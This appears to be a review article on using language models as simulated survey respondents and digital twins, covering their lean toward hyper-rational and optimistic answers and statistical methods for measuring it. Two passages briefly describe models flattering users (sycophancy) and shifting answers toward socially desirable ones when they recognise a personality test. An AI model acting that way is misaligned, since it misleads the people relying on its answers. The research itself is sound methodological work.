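# Hyper-rationality and optimism in language-model simulations of people, and their effect on predictions about technology

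## How language models are used to stand in for people

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. Since 2022, researchers have used them to answer questionnaires and take part in experiments in place of people. The researcher describes a person in the prompt, asks a question, and treats the model's reply as that person's answer. Many papers call a collection of these simulated respondents a silicon sample. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the ambitious aim of producing data that researchers can use as if it came from human participants.

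Simulated respondents are cheap and quick, but they differ from people in ways that do not seem random. They tend to be hyper-rational, giving the correct, consistent or payoff-maximising answer more often than the people they represent, and optimistic, taking a more favourable view of people, outcomes or technology. A larger sample reduces random error but does not remove a directional lean, meaning a difference that points the same way across many questions. For example, if a million simulated customers are each a little too keen on a new app, the forecast of its sales will be very precise but too high.

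### One simulation, step by step

In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people in Toronto and Vancouver whether it was fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called it unfair or very unfair. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) put the same question to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*.

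The experiment used six personas, which are descriptions of a person included in the prompt. Each was a single line, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". The shovel story followed, with four possible answers from very unfair to completely fair. The model chose one, and a script recorded it. The experiment tested each persona with four new shovel prices ($16, $20, $40 and $100) and repeated each of the 24 combinations 100 times, for 2,400 answers in all. Repetition is useful because the model picks its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called the temperature.

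The left-leaning personas always judged the original increase unfair, while the conservative and libertarian ones were more accepting of it. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical. A hundred real people who share a political label would seldom all give the same answer, so this small exercise hints at under-dispersion, the tendency of simulated answers to vary less than human ones.

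Larger studies follow the same plan. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, reduce a human study to two operations, Show and Ask, with program code in between to assign conditions and count rounds. Show adds information to the simulated respondent's prompt, and Ask poses a question and records the reply. The model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the program pastes the earlier exchange back in, so researchers can choose what the respondent remembers. They can therefore ask the same simulated respondent every version of a question without it remembering the others, whereas seeing every version would reveal the study's purpose to a human respondent.

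A long persona can include a person's past survey answers. The prompt in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) begins with these answers, or a summary of them, followed by the new questions and an instruction to answer "as if you were taking this survey". It ends with the required reply format. If the program cannot read the reply, it repeats the request up to ten times.

Each of these settings can affect the results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tests four of them: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling answers on a scale. Liu and colleagues note that the wording of the prompt and the order of the options also matter. A result obtained with one model, persona and question format may not hold if any of them changes.

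### Kinds of simulated respondent

The shovel study used demographic personas, which give a few facts about a person, such as politics, age, income or country. In a simulation of the European Social Survey that *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites, adding the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But Anthis and colleagues warn that a model given only "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" may stereotype, answering as the most typical member of that group.

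A digital twin is built from far more data, all of it from one real person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They turned most of each person's questions and answers into a long text that served as the persona, and held back 88 questions so they could compare the twin's answers with the person's own. In a fourth wave, the same people answered the 88 questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were. Researchers at Stanford built twins from interview transcripts instead.

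Unlike personas, fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on records of what people answered or chose. Anthis and colleagues cite Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on data from 160 experiments with human subjects. It predicted behaviour better than existing cognitive models.

Simulated respondents can also interact. *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. Each agent receives a message and the state of a shared environment, acts, updates its memory and plans its next move. The environment then changes before the next round. Researchers have built simulated towns, hospitals and labour markets this way. Because one agent's output becomes another's input, a bias that is harmless in a survey could spread between agents.

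Instead of having the model role-play people, some researchers ask it to predict, as an outside expert, how people will respond. Anthis and colleagues expect this to work better as developers put more effort into post-training, which turns a model first trained to predict text into a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Post-training may contribute to both hyper-rationality and optimism, because it trains the model to be correct and pleasant, while survey respondents need not be either. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared six open models with and without post-training as simulated respondents, and Anthis and colleagues describe the results as mixed. A model without post-training may continue writing a questionnaire instead of answering it.

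### From method to industry

The practice began in political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) simulated each respondent in large American surveys by giving GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a first-person description of that person. The simulated answers reproduced many of the surveys' overall patterns. Horton and colleagues brought the idea to economics a few months later under the name *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They see simulation as closer to theory than to data, a way to generate hypotheses that must then be confirmed with real people.

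Critics soon found that simulated answers misrepresented the variation between and within groups, and that changing the order or labels of the options could shift the answers, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recounts. The problem persisted in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (August 2026) compared a quick and a slow way of drawing samples from GPT-5.4. The quick way did as well or better, but both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

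Academic researchers can now simulate people easily. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) presents a platform where a researcher uploads an ordinary survey file and receives answers from digital twins in minutes, in the same format as human data. Liu and colleagues had 12 social scientists try their own simulation tool. The social scientists saw value in it for understanding published procedures and piloting studies, but insisted that simulated results cannot replace human evidence.

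Toubia and colleagues list ten companies that sell simulated samples for customer research, including the pollster Ipsos and Expected Parrot, in which Horton and his co-authors have a financial interest. Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs have worked on a method in which the model writes a free-text reaction to a product and a second program places it on a rating scale. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, the method ranked products by purchase intent across 57 surveys on personal-care products, with about 90% of the reliability of people repeating their own ratings. The start-up Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion in July 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. One of its clients, the pharmacy chain CVS Health, had used 400,000 AI twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine.

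Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99%, based on its own figures. That range means little unless we know how well random guessing would score and how closely people match their own answers when asked again. Toubia and colleagues measured accuracy by how close an answer was to the person's own on the response scale. In their data, random guessing scored 59%, the digital twins scored 72%, and people who answered the same questions a second time scored 82%.

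### Four meanings of "rational"

Papers on simulated respondents use the same word for at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others. Toubia and colleagues ran experiments on both people and their digital twins that provide good examples.

Researchers asked people and their language-model twins how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning a high or a low number. People's guesses drift towards a number they have just heard, an effect known as anchoring. About 10% of people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins, which showed no anchoring. Anchoring doesn't affect a respondent who already knows the answer, so this result concerns knowledge more than reasoning.

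The Allais problem offers a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble in two forms, which differ only in a part that both gambles share. A consistent chooser picks the safer gamble in both forms or the riskier one in both, but people often switch. Toubia and colleagues showed each participant only one form and compared the two groups. People's choices differed between the forms, while every language-model twin took the lower-risk, lower-reward gamble whichever form it received. The twins were consistent as a group, but they were also cautious, since the riskier gamble has the higher expected value in the usual versions of the problem.

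The expected value of a choice is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, and the task is to guess the next colour. Always guessing red maximises expected value and succeeds 70% of the time. Guessing red on 70% of the rounds feels more natural but succeeds only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). On a task of this kind, all the twins chose the better strategy, compared with about 30% of people.

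People instead often show bounded rationality, which means that they make decisions with limited attention, knowledge and time, and rely on rules of thumb. The economist Ryan Oprea tested for it with 100 closed boxes, some of which held $25. In one version, participants received the contents of a single random box. In another, they received the average of all 100, so nothing was left to chance and ten full boxes were worth exactly $2.50. Participants overvalued rare prizes and undervalued common ones in both versions, and Oprea concluded that the difficulty of the calculation caused the errors, not the risk. Others reply that the participants had misread the instructions. When Horton and colleagues simulated the test, the stronger models of the day mostly gave the expected value by default. They made the human errors most clearly when their persona included the words "you are very bad at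 math".

The term "payoff-maximising" is ambiguous unless it specifies whose payoff is meant. In a dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide money with another. A purely self-interested player takes as much as he can, while a player who cares about efficiency picks the division with the largest total, whoever receives it. Without a persona, Llama-3-70B played more selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek favoured the larger total. None of the four played like people. The mixture of GPT-4o personas that came closest to the human choices was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with efficiency and 10% concerned with equality. Wang and colleagues conclude from the literature that economic simulations are "generally rational" and fit the maximising of utility, but this doesn't settle whose payoff is maximised, because utility can include a concern for others.

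### Kinds of optimism, and social desirability

Optimism also takes three forms. Optimism about people shows in trusting others and expecting them to cooperate or tell the truth. Optimism about outcomes is the belief that things will turn out well, such as that a treatment will work. Optimism about technology includes both the belief that a device or system is useful and safe and a stated willingness to adopt it. A person can trust the neighbours and dread facial recognition, so evidence of one form is not evidence of the others. Each form is measured against what the people being simulated believe. Those people may be wrong, so a simulated respondent that is more hopeful than the public can still be closer to the truth.

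Optimism and hyper-rationality are hard to tell apart. Toubia and colleagues described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but itself kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their language-model twins. The twins also rated a surgeon's decision more favorably than people did, and the researchers wonder whether twins trust the medical profession more. That is possible, but a respondent with no view of doctors could also accept the vaccine because 5% is less than 10%.

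Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, is a separate effect. It changes what respondents report, whatever they believe, and it also distorts human surveys, so the human benchmark is itself a little off. Anthis and colleagues see a parallel in sycophancy, the tendency of models to please the user. On many questions the approved answer is also the optimistic one, as when a survey asks whether most people are honest. Privacy can be an exception, because the approved answer is to express concern about one's data, which is less optimistic than being at ease about it.

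### What each kind of evidence can show

Nearly all of the evidence is vulnerable to leakage, in which a model reproduces a published finding because it met the finding in training, not because it simulates people well. Leakage can hide a model's bias, because a model that has learned about a famous human error may repeat it and look more human than it would on an unfamiliar problem. Horton and colleagues tried to rule this out by translating the shovel question into ten languages and by having GPT-4 write new versions, some of them designed to break the link between politics and tolerance of price rises. In the new versions, left-leaning personas were never more tolerant of the price rises than right-leaning ones. The pattern was less clear in translation, where liberal personas were more tolerant than moderate ones and conservative personas hardly differed from the moderates. The new versions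 suggest that the result doesn't depend on memorized wording, but the link between politics and views on prices is itself common in the training text. Results that were unpublished when the model was trained provide a stronger test, and Anthis and colleagues found three studies that used such data.

The main kinds of evidence answer different questions.

| Evidence | What researchers compare | What it can show |
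|---|---|---|
| Choice tasks and games | Simulated choices with a known correct or best-paying answer, and with human choices | Hyper-rationality in one stated sense, but little about attitudes |
| Matched twins | Each twin's answers with the same person's | Whether a lean persists when the persona is rich, and for whom |
| Surveys | The average and spread of simulated and human answers | Optimism and under-dispersion, as far as the human answers are honest |
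| Simulated groups | How opinions or prices move over many rounds | Whether interaction enlarges a lean, though a human benchmark is often missing |
| Replicated experiments | The effect of a treatment on simulated respondents and on people | Whether a simulation predicts change, which it can do while its levels are wrong |
| Tests of remedies | The same simulation before and after one alteration | What causes a lean, and how much of it a fix removes |

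## How a lean toward rationality or optimism is measured

Most of the summary numbers used to compare simulated respondents with people measure how close the simulated answers are to the human ones. They don't measure whether the simulated answers miss in a consistent direction, so a simulation can score well on closeness and still lean strongly toward rationality or optimism.

### Individual accuracy

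Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, ran 19 studies on people and their digital twins, drawn from the same panel that Toubia and colleagues built. They matched each twin's answer with the person's own and calculated:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale)

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, regardless of which is higher. On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6, so a twin that answers 4 when the person answered 2 has an accuracy of 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

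This measure gives a generous 0.50 to an answer that misses by two points on a scale from 1 to 5, so random guessing also scores fairly high. If a person answers 3, a random guess lands 1.2 points away on average and scores 0.70. If the person answers 1, it lands 2 points away on average and scores 0.50. Random guessing scores 0.60 overall if people's answers are spread evenly over the five options, and more if they favour the middle. It scored 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' data. A program that always answered 3 would score 0.70 with an evenly spread population, without using any information about the people.

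Some papers divide a twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. Toubia and colleagues' twins score 88% by this method (72 ÷ 82), but random guessing would score 72% (59 ÷ 82). A fairer scale sets random guessing at 0 and human consistency at 1. On that scale, the twins score (72 − 59) ÷ (82 − 59), or 0.57.

When answers have no natural order, researchers count exact matches. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Random guessing matched 35% of answers, and always choosing the most common answer matched 59.3%. After two weeks, people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A simulation needs to beat 59.3%, because it can reach that score without telling one person from another.

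Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a Lithuanian workplace survey to compare 37 language models with a purely statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers. On a composite of six measures, the best language model scored 0.81, the statistical model scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

None of these figures shows whether a twin's answers are too high or too low. If a person answers 4, a twin that answers 3 and a twin that answers 5 are equally accurate.

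### Correlation across people

Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Peng and colleagues use an example to show how correlation differs from accuracy. Two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts alone might answer 3 and 3, while twins with full personas might answer 3 and 5. Every answer misses by one point, so both pairs have an accuracy of 0.83, but only the second pair has the two people in the right order, which gives it a correlation of 1. The first pair's answers don't vary, so its correlation is undefined, and the researchers count such cases as 0.

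*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also argues for reporting both figures, because twins whose answers are all close to the human average can be accurate without ranking anyone correctly.

The second pair in the example is also one point too high for both people. Adding a point to every simulated answer doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation is not evidence against optimism.

Papers also calculate correlation in two ways that are not comparable. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate across people. Others take one person at a time and correlate across questions, which tends to give a higher figure. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "honesty matters" than with "I enjoy being cheated", so even a twin that gives generic answers will correlate with almost anyone's answers across questions.

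### The average and the spread

Two further measures compare the groups as wholes. Suppose people and simulated respondents rate the statement "I would feel safe in a driverless taxi" from 1 to 7. The human answers average 3.8, with a standard deviation (SD, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average) of 1.6. The simulated answers average 4.4, with an SD of 0.9. Then:

Glass's delta = (simulated mean − human mean) ÷ human SD = (4.4 − 3.8) ÷ 1.6 = 0.375

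SD ratio = simulated SD ÷ human SD = 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.56

The positive delta means that the simulated respondents are more favourable than the real ones, by just over a third of a human standard deviation. This difference crosses the neutral point of 4, so the simulated public appears slightly trusting when the real public is slightly wary. An SD ratio below 1 means that the simulated answers vary less than the human ones (under-dispersion).

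Peng and colleagues divide the gap between simulated and human answers by the human SD because the simulated answers vary less. Dividing a gap of 0.6 points by the simulated SD would give 0.67 instead of 0.375, and the narrower spread would be mistaken for extra optimism.

A simulation with a delta of 0.375 estimates the population average about as well as asking seven randomly chosen people, however many people it simulates. The average of n randomly chosen people typically misses the population average by 1 ÷ √n standard deviations, which is about 0.38 when n is seven.

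The two measures should be read together. If both sets of answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 14% of the people and 11% of the simulated respondents would choose 6 or 7, even though the simulated average is higher. About 21% of the people and 2% of the simulated respondents would choose 1 or 2. A taxi company that relied on the simulation would overestimate the typical customer's trust, slightly underestimate the number of enthusiasts, and miss almost all of the firm opponents.

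### From differences to a directional lean

A single item is weak evidence of a lean, so researchers average over many items. They often average the absolute value of delta, which removes the direction of each error. For example, four items with deltas of 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 have an average absolute delta of 0.35, and so do four items with deltas of 0.4, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.4. Only the first set leans towards optimism, because the errors in the second cancel out. Peng and colleagues' average absolute delta of 0.352 could have come from either pattern. Chance also keeps the average absolute delta above zero in practice, since two samples of 100 people from the same population would differ by about 0.11 on average.

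Park and colleagues report both the size of the errors and their political direction. Simulated respondents with demographic personas missed the human averages by 0.31 SD when direction was ignored, but on the 92 questions related to political ideology, their answers leaned liberal by only 0.03 SD. This does not rule out a lean toward optimism, which would have to be scored separately.

To test for optimism, a researcher first scores every item so that a higher number always means a more favourable answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer of 6 to "Driverless taxis are dangerous" becomes 8 − 6, or 2. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) do the same for five personality traits. They flip the sign for neuroticism, the only trait on which a low score is desirable, so that positive numbers always mean a more desirable answer.

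The researcher then counts how many items lean each way. Suppose the simulated respondents are more favourable than people on 14 of 18 items. Without any lean, each item would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a tossed coin. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 in 262,144, or about 0.015. Since 14 items leaning towards pessimism would have been just as notable, the researcher doubles this to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. With 13 of 18 items, the p-value would be 0.10, which is weak evidence.

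This calculation, called a sign test, assumes that the items are independent. Three questions about driverless taxis, put to the same people in the same survey, are closer to one observation than to three. If the 18 items cover six topics, it is safer to average within each topic and count how many topics lean each way. If five of the six lean the same way, the p-value is 0.22, and even if all six do, it falls only to 0.03. For the same reason, Peng and colleagues recommend checking whether differences point the same way across separate domains. The sign test also ignores the size of the differences, so the average signed delta should be reported with it, since fourteen tiny leans towards optimism and four large ones towards pessimism might average out to no lean.

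Under-dispersion can also look like a lean. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that each simulated respondent used less of the answer scale than a person did, with an SD of 0.79 across its answers compared with 1.19. If people dislike a technology and rate it 2 out of 7 on average, simulated respondents that avoid the ends of the scale might average 3 and look optimistic. They would look pessimistic about a technology that people love, for the same reason. A fair set of items therefore includes things the public likes as well as things it fears. In the taxi example, squeezing answers towards the middle could not explain the whole difference, because the simulated average is on the other side of neutral from the human average.

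### Telling optimism from a habit of agreeing

If every survey item is a favourable statement, a respondent who agrees with everything will look like an optimist. Researchers call this tendency to agree acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that it shifts people's answers by around 10%.

The usual safeguard is to word half of the items in reverse. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, set out the reasoning as a formula. An answer is the sum of the respondent's attitude, a habit of choosing high or low numbers, and noise. Reversing an item reverses the effect of the attitude but not of the habit. It follows that:

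attitude = midpoint + ½ (favourable-item mean − unfavourable-item mean)

habit = ½ (favourable-item mean + unfavourable-item mean) − midpoint

Neither mean here includes reverse scoring. This invented example uses a 1-to-7 scale with a midpoint of 4.

| | "AI will improve daily life" | "AI will make daily life worse" | Attitude | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Simulated respondents | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

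Judged by the favourable statement alone, the simulated respondents seem 0.6 points more optimistic. With both statements, the difference in attitude is only 0.1 points, and the other 0.5 comes from a stronger tendency to agree.

Language models can favour "yes" or "no" regardless of what a question asks, but they do not all favour the same answer. Braun asked five models about legal texts, either as a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") or as a yes/no question. For the English texts, the yes/no form produced between 31% and 203% more answers on the "no" side. When the question became "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", four of the five models still said "no" more often, although "no" now meant agreement. The German and Polish texts showed no clear pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour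 "yes" and others "no". An optimistic model that favours "no" could look pessimistic when asked about favourable statements, so balanced wording helps avoid both missing a real lean and finding a false one.

Meyer and colleagues measured how much the habit affects answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire. People who scored high on the forward-worded items for a trait scored low on the reverse-worded ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Across 56 language models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, meaning that models that gave high numbers to one kind of item also gave high numbers to the other, whatever the items said. The habit explained 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. The models' answers looked very consistent on questionnaires worded in one direction, but their consistency fell to near zero when the wording was balanced.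 The models answered without personas, so the study doesn't show how far a persona weakens the habit.

In choice tasks, too, a preference for the letter B can look like a preference for the rational or riskier option if that option is always labeled B, so the researcher needs to swap the labels on half of the problems.

Balanced wording does not remove social desirability bias, because respondents who want to look good will agree with flattering statements and disagree with unflattering ones. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave GPT-4 a personality test either one question at a time or in batches of 20. In batches, where the model could more easily recognise the test, its answers moved 1.22 human standard deviations towards the desirable end. Reversing all the items reduced the shift to 0.54,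 which is still substantial. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result shows that a habit of agreeing does not always fully explain a favourable lean.

Okada and colleagues offer pairs of statements that are about equally desirable and ask which describes the respondent better, so that respondents can't simply pick the more flattering one. Across nine models, this greatly reduced the shift in answers caused by an instruction to make the best possible impression, while mostly preserving the personality differences written into the personas. A survey of optimism could use this method by pairing "most people can be trusted" with an equally admirable statement about something else. Matching statements by desirability is the hard part. In this study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was, and the researchers checked those ratings against human norms.

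### Distance to the rational answer

For hyper-rationality, the natural measure is how far the simulated average has moved from the human average towards the rational answer:

distance moved = (simulated mean − human mean) ÷ (rational answer − human mean)

In a public goods game, each of four players has $10 and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar contributed, so contributing nothing maximises that player's earnings. If people contribute 50% on average and simulated respondents 30%, the distance is (30 − 50) ÷ (0 − 50), or 0.4, which means the simulated respondents are 40% of the way from human behaviour to the payoff-maximising choice. A value of 0 would mean that they match people, 1 that they are fully rational, and a negative value that they are further from the rational answer than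 people are.

The result depends on which answer is defined as rational. The group as a whole does best when everyone contributes everything. If 100% is taken as the rational answer, the same data give (30 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or −0.4.

The formula also works for questions with a correct answer. On Toubia and colleagues' question about African countries, 10% of people and 98.8% of twins were right, so the twins' score was 99% of the way from the human score to a perfect one. For a bias such as anchoring, the formula uses the difference between the answers of a group that heard a high number and a group that heard a low one, which would be zero if the answers were rational.

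The measure becomes unstable when people are already close to the rational answer. If people contribute 4% and simulated respondents contribute nothing, the distance is 1, although the gap is only four percentage points. The measure also doesn't show the individual choices behind an average. An average contribution of 30% could mean that every simulated respondent gives 30%, or that 40% are perfectly selfish and give nothing while the rest give half, which is the human average. The raw averages and the full spread of choices should therefore be reported with the ratio. Park and colleagues use a related measure of whether simulated choices in five economic games are closer to the earnings-maximising choice or to what people did.

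### The case for unpublished test material

Leakage can distort all of these measures. It is a particular problem when measuring rationality, because famous experiments are mostly known for showing human errors, and a model may repeat those errors from memory.

Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. They used the classic organ donation experiment, published in 2003, and another about enrolling in a green energy plan. The language-model twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation and none for green energy, while the people showed the opposite pattern. The twins therefore look less rational than people in the organ donation experiment and more rational in the green energy one. They probably gave the published answer where they could recognise the experiment. Peng and colleagues call the green energy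 version novel, but they cite a 2008 study of green energy defaults, so the contrast is between a very well-known design and a less well-known one.

The example also shows why old human results make a poor benchmark and why new material needs new human answers. The twins' organ donation answers would have matched the 2003 paper, but the human panel showed no such effect in 2025.

Some researchers check for leakage by asking models to recite the test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models could recall at most 4.7% of their questionnaire items word for word, and that recall was unrelated to how well a model did. This suggests the models hadn't memorised most of the wording, but a model can know that defaults raise organ donation rates without being able to recite the question. A recall test therefore can't replace testing models on questions and results that were unpublished when their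 training ended.

### Choosing items and labels before seeing the results

Even with new items, researchers have many decisions to make, and making them after seeing the results can produce a false finding. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires with 252 combinations of settings. Among the real people, belief in a just world correlated at 0.26 with a preference between racial groups. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The best combination gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

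With that much variation, some combination will nearly always look excellent. The same study split the human sample in two at random many times and compared how closely one half and each simulation matched the correlation in the other half. At least one simulation came closer than the human half in 99.7% of the splits, but on average only 45% of the simulations did. Combinations that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to reproduce the correlation between the questionnaires less accurately. A researcher who chooses the measure after running the simulation can therefore make the same simulation look good or bad.

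Researchers have as much freedom in labelling items as in choosing settings. Suppose nine of 18 items lean towards optimism and nine towards pessimism. If five of the pessimistic items are ambiguous enough to relabel as optimistic, the count becomes 14 to 4, and the sign test gives the p-value of 0.03 mentioned earlier. Many items are that ambiguous. For example, support for regulating a technology could express distrust of companies or confidence in government.

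The best-known evidence for optimism comes from Peng and colleagues, who preregistered 31 broad comparisons between digital twins and people before collecting data. They found the "pro-human" and "pro-technology" patterns afterwards, in exploratory analysis. Their pro-technology results include twins reporting less use of platforms such as Netflix and TikTok than people did, which could equally count as evidence against that pattern. Their pro-human results include a greater willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. The news release on the study, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, described the twins as "more optimistic than people about human behavior and technology". The study did measure the individual differences, but the claim that they share a direction is a hypothesis that needs testing on a new set of items. Park and colleagues preregistered their core analyses,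 but not their measures of distortion, which include hyper-rationality.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose their measures, comparisons and corrections before running any model, and disclosed the two additions they made later. A study of optimism could do the same. It could also ask people who have not seen the results to decide which answer to each item is favourable, and drop the items on which they disagree.

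## Choice tasks and economic games with a known rational answer

A classic problem in the psychology of choice offers 3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of 4,000 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, 3,200 (0.8 × 4,000), but when Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky posed the problem in 1979, 80% of people took the sure 3,000. The preference reverses for losses. Most people would rather risk an 80% chance of losing 4,000 than lose 3,000 for certain, although the gamble loses more on average.

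Problems like this suit the study of hyper-rationality because a researcher can calculate the rational answer, though that answer depends on the theory of rationality. If rationality means maximising expected value, taking the sure 3,000 is a mistake. Expected utility theory, the usual standard in economics, allows each extra dollar to matter less than the one before. Someone who values money by its square root gets a utility of 54.8 from the sure sum and 50.6 from the gamble (0.8 × 63.2), so the sure sum is their rational choice. A simulated respondent that always gambles earns more on average than this person but isn't necessarily more rational.

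### Choosing between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used expected value as its standard of rationality. The human data came from choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems that each describe two gambling machines by their prizes and probabilities. At least 15 people answered each problem. The comparison used the 9,831 problems that displayed the probabilities and gave people feedback.

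Liu and colleagues tested five models from the first half of 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. In separate tasks, the models predicted what one participant would choose, estimated the share of participants who would choose each machine, and chose as if they were a participant. Claude did only the first task because of its cost. The researchers told the models to answer with only A or B in some prompts, and to think step by step before answering in others. The table gives the correlations for the models that played the participant.

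| | With expected value, answer only | With expected value, step by step | With human choices, answer only | With human choices, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlate with expected value at 0.48. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation far above that for the three larger models, but improved their match with human choices much less. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human choices rose only from 0.58 to 0.62, and its average squared error grew. The reasoning also removed the variation between simulated participants. On a sample of 1,000 problems, the step-by-step answers to each problem were the same on every repetition. The results were similar when the models predicted a participant's choice,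 with GPT-4o's predictions correlating with expected value at 0.94.

Without the reasoning, all four models followed expected value less closely than people do, so one line in the prompt can turn a model that is less rational than people into one that is more rational. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct predictions. The best fit was a mixture in which the model mostly weighted prizes by their probabilities but sometimes ignored the probabilities. In the opening problem, a model that ignored the probabilities would treat 4,000 and nothing as equally likely, value the gamble at 2,000, and choose the sure 3,000. Most people also choose the 3,000, but the model would do so without being cautious.

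Adding an age and a gender to the prompt made no difference. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions for men and women aged 18 to 85 all correlated with expected value at 0.96 or 0.97. When the prompt asked what a monkey would choose, that correlation fell to 0.87, while the correlation with actual human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. The model can evidently predict less rational choices, but a short description of a person doesn't lead it to do so.

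Each prompt described the decision-maker as having "the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". This weakens the result, because some of the lean towards expected value may come from the wording rather than from an assumption about people.

### Why a rational simulation can seem human

Readers often find simulated people believable, even though simulated choices differ this much from real ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because people overrate each other's rationality in the same way the models do. They tested the idea with a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, in which participants looked at 47 choices that someone else had made between bags of coloured candy and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular colour. For example, choosing a single black candy over a bag of four other colours is good evidence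 of a taste for black, while taking the only bag on offer is no evidence of any preference.

A rational observer would assume that people usually choose what they value more, then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to infer the values behind each choice. The participants' rankings correlated with this ideal observer's at 0.98. When GPT-4o compared two choices at a time and reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.95 and with the participants' at 0.97. Another version replaced the candy with electric shocks, so each choice was of the least bad option. The participants' rankings matched the ideal observer's less closely in that version, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated more strongly with theirs (0.87) than with any rational model's (0.74 at most).

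The result makes the explanation plausible. A reader who expects others to act sensibly will find a sensible simulation convincing, so how realistic a simulation seems is a poor way to judge it. The evidence is indirect, though, because Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambling choices that the models had predicted. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people did predict others' choices under risk. Participants underestimated how cautious others were in choices where most people are cautious, and how reckless they were in choices where most people are reckless. Human predictions therefore lean towards expected value too, and it is still unclear whether the models' predictions lean further.

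Liu and colleagues also suggest that the training text is a cause. Writers and editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication, so a model learns from text with fewer mistakes than people make when they think.

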